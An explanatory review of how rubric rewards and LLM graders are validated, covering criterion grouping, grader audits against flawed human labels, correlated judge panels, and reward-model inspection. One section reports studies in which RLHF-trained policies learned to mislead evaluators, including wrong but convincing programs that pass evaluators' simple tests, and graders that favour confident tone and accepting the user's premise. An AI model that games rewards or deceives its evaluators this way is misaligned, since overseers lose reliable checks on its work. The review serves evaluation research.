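Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, split into a group of six and a group of four, and the advice to go to hospital is in the larger group. One answer leaves out that advice but meets the other nine criteria. Another meets all six in the larger group and two of the four in the smaller one. Simple addition scores them 0.9 and 0.8. Grouping, which gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria, scores them 0.4 and 0.6 and so reverses their ranking.

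Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Also rewriting each group as one description and adding a condition that cancels the group's credit raised it to 36.8. Limiting the length of answers raised it only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

But 36.8 is still far below the untrained policy's 54.1. The study attributes the remaining loss to adding up the groups. Putting every criterion into a single group, which leaves nothing to add up, reached only 36.9, which casts doubt on that explanation. However, the single-group version also gave many answers to the same question identical rewards, so it may have scored low because the policy had less to learn from. The remaining loss probably comes partly from adding up the groups and partly from missing criteria.

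The same study includes a test that needs no human labels and no training. The researchers edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. A developer who saw these results would know before training that the reward favored the wrong things, even if the grader applied every criterion perfectly.

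### Blind comparisons of trained policies

The best available remedy for an incomplete rubric is to have people compare two policies' answers without using the rubric or knowing which policy wrote which answer. Comparing the training grader with a stronger AI grader isn't a full substitute. *Rubric Dropout* makes this second comparison every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects. This is a good way to catch mistakes in applying the rubric, but it can't show what the rubric leaves out, because both graders use the same criteria.

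AI judges without a rubric can also disagree sharply with each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared a trained policy with an untrained one on science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy 1.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90.3% of the time. When AI judges differ this much, a developer needs people to decide which policy is better.

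Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, ran a blind comparison with human experts. Their method tries to remove unreliable criteria from the reward. For each question, the policy writes 16 answers and the judge checks every criterion five times on each one. The method keeps a criterion if it is at least 55% likely that

variance between answers ≥ variance between repeated verdicts on the same answer / 5

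The first variance is large when some answers are consistently more likely to pass than others. The second is large when the judge often gives different verdicts on the same answer. The method also keeps criteria with very high weights and those with too little evidence to decide.

This filter removes random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge accepts the same bad answers all five times, the criterion looks perfectly reliable. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only whether verdicts are reproducible, and they used human experts to check whether the verdicts were correct.

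The first check compared individual verdicts with expert labels and found more than 95% agreement. But the answers came from the first of 8 or 12 passes through the training questions, so the figure doesn't describe the policy's later answers. The improvement over the unfiltered method is also hard to explain. With one judge, the share of wrong verdicts fell from 28% to 2%, although the filter removed only about 15% of verdicts. Something else must account for the rest of the drop, perhaps that the experts labelled each method's verdicts separately.

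The second check avoids both problems by testing the finished policies. The researchers took 100 new questions from HealthBench and 100 from PRBench, a set of professional tasks in law and finance. For each one, experts saw an answer from a Qwen3-4B policy trained with the filter and one from a policy trained without it, in random order. They chose the better answer overall or called a tie:

| Questions | Filtered policy preferred | Tie | Unfiltered policy preferred |
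|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 72 | 19 | 9 |
| PRBench | 79 | 3 | 18 |

Excluding ties, experts preferred the filtered policy in 89% of the HealthBench comparisons (95% interval, 80% to 94%) and 81% of the PRBench comparisons (73% to 88%), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. These preferences are much stronger evidence for the method than its gains of about 2 to 3.5 points when an AI judge scored responses with the same benchmarks' rubrics.

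But both policies had gone through rubric training, so the comparison doesn't show that either was better than the untrained model. Both could have started giving longer and less accurate answers, as the policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' study did. A developer who wants to know whether training helped should include answers from the untrained policy, or from the last checkpoint that passed a human check. Asking the experts for their reasons can also suggest what to add to the rubric.

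Blind comparisons also need enough pairs. If people prefer one policy 60% of the time, a comparison of 100 pairs without ties will detect that preference only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires nearly 200 pairs. Blind comparisons are also a poor way to find rare faults, since a fault that affects 0.1% of a policy's answers has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 answers.

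## What can an audit miss when the human labels are wrong?

An audit measures how often a grader agrees with human labels, which equals the grader's accuracy only if the labels are always right. When some labels are wrong, a good grader can look less accurate than it is, and a grader that makes the same mistakes as the labelers can look more accurate than it is. The second error is more dangerous in training because the audit counts the shared mistakes as correct verdicts.

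### Measured agreement and true accuracy

Suppose people mislabel 10% of answers. A perfect grader disagrees with them on exactly those answers, so its measured agreement is 90%. A grader could score higher only by repeating some of the people's mistakes.

Now suppose a grader is wrong on 15% of answers, including all of the 10% that people get wrong. It disagrees with people on only the other 5%, so measured agreement is 95% although its true accuracy is 85%. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

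measured agreement = 1 − grader's error rate − people's error rate + 2 × share of answers that both get wrong

The same grader and the same human error rate can therefore give very different results:

| Answers that both get wrong | Measured agreement | Grader's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 85% |
| 1.5% (independent mistakes) | 78% | 85% |
| 5% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 95% | 85% |

A better grader that makes mistakes on only 5% of answers, independently of the human labelers' mistakes, would agree with the human labels on 86% of answers. A developer who compared the two graders by agreement could easily choose the worse one.

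Label errors distort the false positive rate more when bad answers are rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good, and people mislabel a random 5% of each kind. They label 140 answers bad, but 45 of those are good. A perfect grader passes all 45, so it appears to have a false positive rate of 32%. Errors that the grader and people share lower the measured rate instead. If the grader passes 20 of the 100 bad answers and people label the same 20 good, the audit shows a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 20%.

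Adding labellers helps only with mistakes they make independently. If three people each mislabel 10% of answers independently, their majority label is wrong on 2.8%, but if a misleading answer fools all three, the majority label is wrong too. Statistical corrections to a grader's pass rate have the same limit, because they move the estimate towards the pass rate human labellers would give. If people pass too many answers, collecting more labels of the same kind only narrows the interval around a pass rate that is too high.

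### Answers with more than one defensible verdict

People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the guideline and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forced choice, in which raters have to pick one verdict even if several seem reasonable, can lead a developer to select the worse judge.

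Suppose an audit has 100 comments, and both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible for 20 of them. When forced to choose one verdict, people call those 20 "not toxic" and Judge A calls them "toxic". When allowed to give both verdicts, people and Judge A do so. Judge B answers only "not toxic" either way. Both judges match people on the other 80 comments. Under forced choice, B agrees with people on all 100 comments and A on 80. When both verdicts are allowed, A agrees on all 100 and B on 80. A website that wants to hide anything arguably toxic should use A, but B would score higher in the usual forced-choice audit.

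Guerdan and colleagues prove that a developer can't determine from forced choices which verdicts people would have accepted unless the guideline tells raters what to do when several seem reasonable. They prefer to add that instruction to the guideline, for example by including a "maybe" option for exactly those cases. Where that isn't possible, they propose collecting response sets, in which each rater marks every verdict that seems reasonable. The developer then compares the share of people who accept each verdict with the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it. Suppose 50% of people accept "toxic" and 80% accept "not toxic", so 30% accept both. If the judge's shares are 70% and 80%, its squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. The best judge is the one with the lowest average error.

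Guerdan and colleagues compared measures of agreement on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, fluency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. For each measure, they took the judge that ranked highest and checked how well it filtered outputs or estimated how common a property was. Judges selected with forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second to last, although Mistral Small was actually the best.

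People made the forced choices in these experiments, but the human response sets were simulated. Guerdan and colleagues varied the chance that someone who had picked the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one, staying within the range they had measured in the models. When that chance was low, a forced-choice measure that compared the full spread of verdicts did nearly as well as response sets. The gap widened once the chance reached about 20% to 30%. The filtering and estimation tests also used response sets as their standard, which favours measures based on them. The 31% figure therefore shows what can happen, and a developer has to ask real raters to find out how often they would accept both verdicts. In the experiments, about 100 items rated both ways were enough to recover most of the benefit.

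### Questions that the grader can't answer

On hard questions, a person and a grader may make the same mistake because neither can work out the answer, so both judge a response by how convincing it looks. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in graders. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all of them, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Five of the models then served as graders.

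The judges agreed well with the experts mainly on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. A correct reference written by a person restored most of the lost agreement. The small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with such a reference than GPT-4o could without one.

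A reference helps only if it is right. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared several references:

| Reference given to the judges | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference was worse than none, and wrong references aren't rare. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. The 0.61 for verified answers suggests that a person may not need to write each reference from scratch, as long as someone competent checks it.

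These results probably overstate the benefit of a human reference a little. The experts also saw the human-written solutions when they marked the answers, so a judge with the same solution is more likely to agree with them, even where the solution is wrong or too narrow. The researchers also left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus or were mostly unsure, so the figures don't cover the most doubtful cases. The judges are old models, and a current one could answer many more of the questions. But a policy can also improve during training until it writes answers that its grader can no longer check.

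### People misled by a trained policy

People who can't check an answer properly may be open to the same kind of persuasion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with paid evaluators and became the best-known evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. A later re-examination has cast serious doubt on part of the paper.

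In one task, the policy answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. For each task, the evaluators saw answers to 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which policy had written them. The gold labels for the passage questions came from people who worked without a time limit, and those for the programs came from a full set of unit tests.

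| Task and training reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. An audit that used these evaluators' labels as its gold standard would have shown an improvement. But the labels were poor even before training, when they were wrong on about 41% to 43% of the passage questions. Guessing between two answers would be wrong on 50%.

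The programming result shows how people and a grader can come to miss the same errors. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with individual evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63). After training, the policy wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed all three to five of an evaluator's own tests, whereas its wrong programs before training usually failed the first one. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

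#### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training program had cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models had not received the passages. The policy therefore usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify correct answers. In their rerun of the original setup, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

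They then repeated the training with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and written reasoning before each answer, using the Chatbot Arena reward model. Accuracy against the answer key rose from 49% to 72%, and over-optimization disappeared. Next, they kept the newer model and written reasoning but shortened the policy's passages and again withheld the passages from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore depended on details of the setup as well as on the missing text.

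Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators often can't check long sources. That is a fair reason to study a weak grader, but the paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text.

The replication covered only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained policies, but this is weak evidence that ordinary training has that effect. The programming result has held up better, although the training program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. The safest reading is that people can be misled when the reward can't distinguish right answers from convincing ones. Wen and colleagues' control fits this, because policies trained on the true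 answers became more accurate and misled people much less often.

### Labels that aren't independently human

Some gold labels share a grader's mistakes because a model helped to make them. Auditors may still call these human labels, so it matters how the labels were made.

#### People who review suggested labels

People who see a model's suggestion tend to adopt it, which raises the model's measured accuracy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* also shows why ordinary quality control doesn't catch this. Five people labelled each text, but all five saw the same suggestion, so taking the majority label couldn't cancel its influence. The researchers included easy questions to check that people understood the task. About 12% of the answers to these were wrong, with no significant difference between people who saw suggestions and people who didn't. Annotators can pay attention and understand the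 task but still be swayed by suggestions on harder cases.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of an exact-match checker on 150 responses to factual questions. ChatGPT proposed a label for each response, and one person reviewed them all. The paper is unusually open about this, describing the result as AI-assisted review and not as agreement between two independent annotators.

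The review confirmed all 64 responses that the checker had marked correct, but found that 40 of the ones it had marked wrong were right. This is plausible, because many checkers reject correct answers that use different wording. But if ChatGPT was too generous and the reviewer followed it, 40 is too high. The exact number matters little here because the main result hardly changed when the researchers applied the new labels, but it would matter a good deal in an audit meant to measure a grader's error rate.

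The simplest remedy is to have annotators make their own judgments before seeing the model's, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did in studying what short texts reveal about their speakers. An expert then reviewed the cases where the two differed. The model had caught some things people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. This order preserves independent labels for measuring the model and still lets people learn from the model.

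#### Panels of models

A panel of models from different companies might seem to provide independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

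*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The training experiments that used three frontier models as the gold standard involved other tasks, but at the same correlation three judges would be worth about 1.7 votes.

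All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges all gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%), while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

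Some of these errors may not be errors at all. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the judges may have chosen a defensible label that narrowly lost the human vote. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoid this problem by comparing a panel with the full spread of human verdicts. They ask how many randomly chosen people would reproduce that spread equally well:

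number of people = average squared error of one random person's label / average squared error of the panel

Suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels. The label of one random person has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. If all the models on a panel choose the most popular label, the panel's error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The panel is then about as accurate as the average of 2 people's labels (0.54/0.26 ≈ 2), however many models it has.

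On three datasets, 32 judges were together worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Choosing less similar judges helped more. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker but less similar ones raised the majority vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A developer who has to use a panel should therefore check how the judges' errors overlap before adding more judges.

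These counts measure how much the panel's members repeat one another. They don't show whether the panel also shares the training grader's mistakes, which is what matters when the panel serves as the gold standard. A developer can find that out only by having people label some of the answers that both the panel and the grader accept.

#### Graders tuned to match another grader

Developers can also tune one grader to agree with another. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* to find out what their reward models had learned. In their method, ARGO, a model writes rubrics, and an LLM judge uses each rubric to choose the better answer in each pair. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that bring the judge's choices closest to a reward model's. The rubrics are therefore compared with a reward model trained on human preferences, rather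 than with human judgments directly.

One reward model was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The rubrics that matched it rewarded a confident tone, accepting the user's premise, and concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. Another was trained on the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies well, and its rubrics put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their preferences may explain only part of the difference. A third reward model, for web pages, scored a page with broken buttons higher because it looked better.

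A rubric that copies these preferences would do well in an audit against the reward model, and perhaps in one against the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Rubrics tuned to the reward model for ordinary users reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics tuned directly to the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices. But they generally define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, and if they did so here, the comparison favours the rubrics tuned to that model. Smoothing also removes only random errors, so a shared taste for confident answers would remain and might become easier to learn.

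ARGO is more useful for inspecting a reward model than for producing gold labels. Someone who reads that a grader favours accepting the user's premise can object to that preference, which is hard to do with only a score. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet shown that deleting such a preference from the rubric improves the policy.

### Ways to get better labels

People label more accurately when they have evidence that the grader and the original labellers lacked, and more time can help them find it. On Wen and colleagues' passage questions, readers with three minutes often misjudged answers that other people had settled without a time limit. The two groups did somewhat different tasks, so time may not explain the whole difference, but three minutes is too little to check an argument against a long passage.

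A tool helps evaluators if it checks something the policy has not learned to pass. Evaluators who ran their own simple tests on programs were still misled, because the policy had learned to pass such tests. The full test sets, which averaged 34 tests per problem, exposed the faults. For other tasks, a search engine or a link to the original source may also expose faults.

Experts are most useful where ordinary labellers can't solve the problem, but they don't remove all doubt. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, annotators with reference solutions gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of answers. Each of the finance questions and its solution also took about an hour to write and check, so a developer may have time to produce reference answers only for a small gold sample.

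If several people have already labelled each answer, reporting how their verdicts divide takes little extra work. A grader's disagreement with the majority is less serious when the labellers split 2–1 than when all three agree. A split may mean that one person was careless or that both verdicts are defensible, and asking the labellers for every verdict they consider reasonable can help to distinguish these cases.

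A developer can also estimate the number of shared errors by rechecking a sample of the labels more carefully. Suppose an audit of 300 answers shows 95% agreement, but the human labelers and the grader made the same mistake on 30 of them. None of those 30 are among the 15 disagreements, so the sample has to include answers on which they agreed. Rechecking a random 60 of the 285 agreements would find about 6 shared mistakes, enough to show that the true accuracy is well below 95%. The people rechecking need more time, better tools or a verified reference answer, because similar people taking a second quick look would probably repeat the same mistakes.
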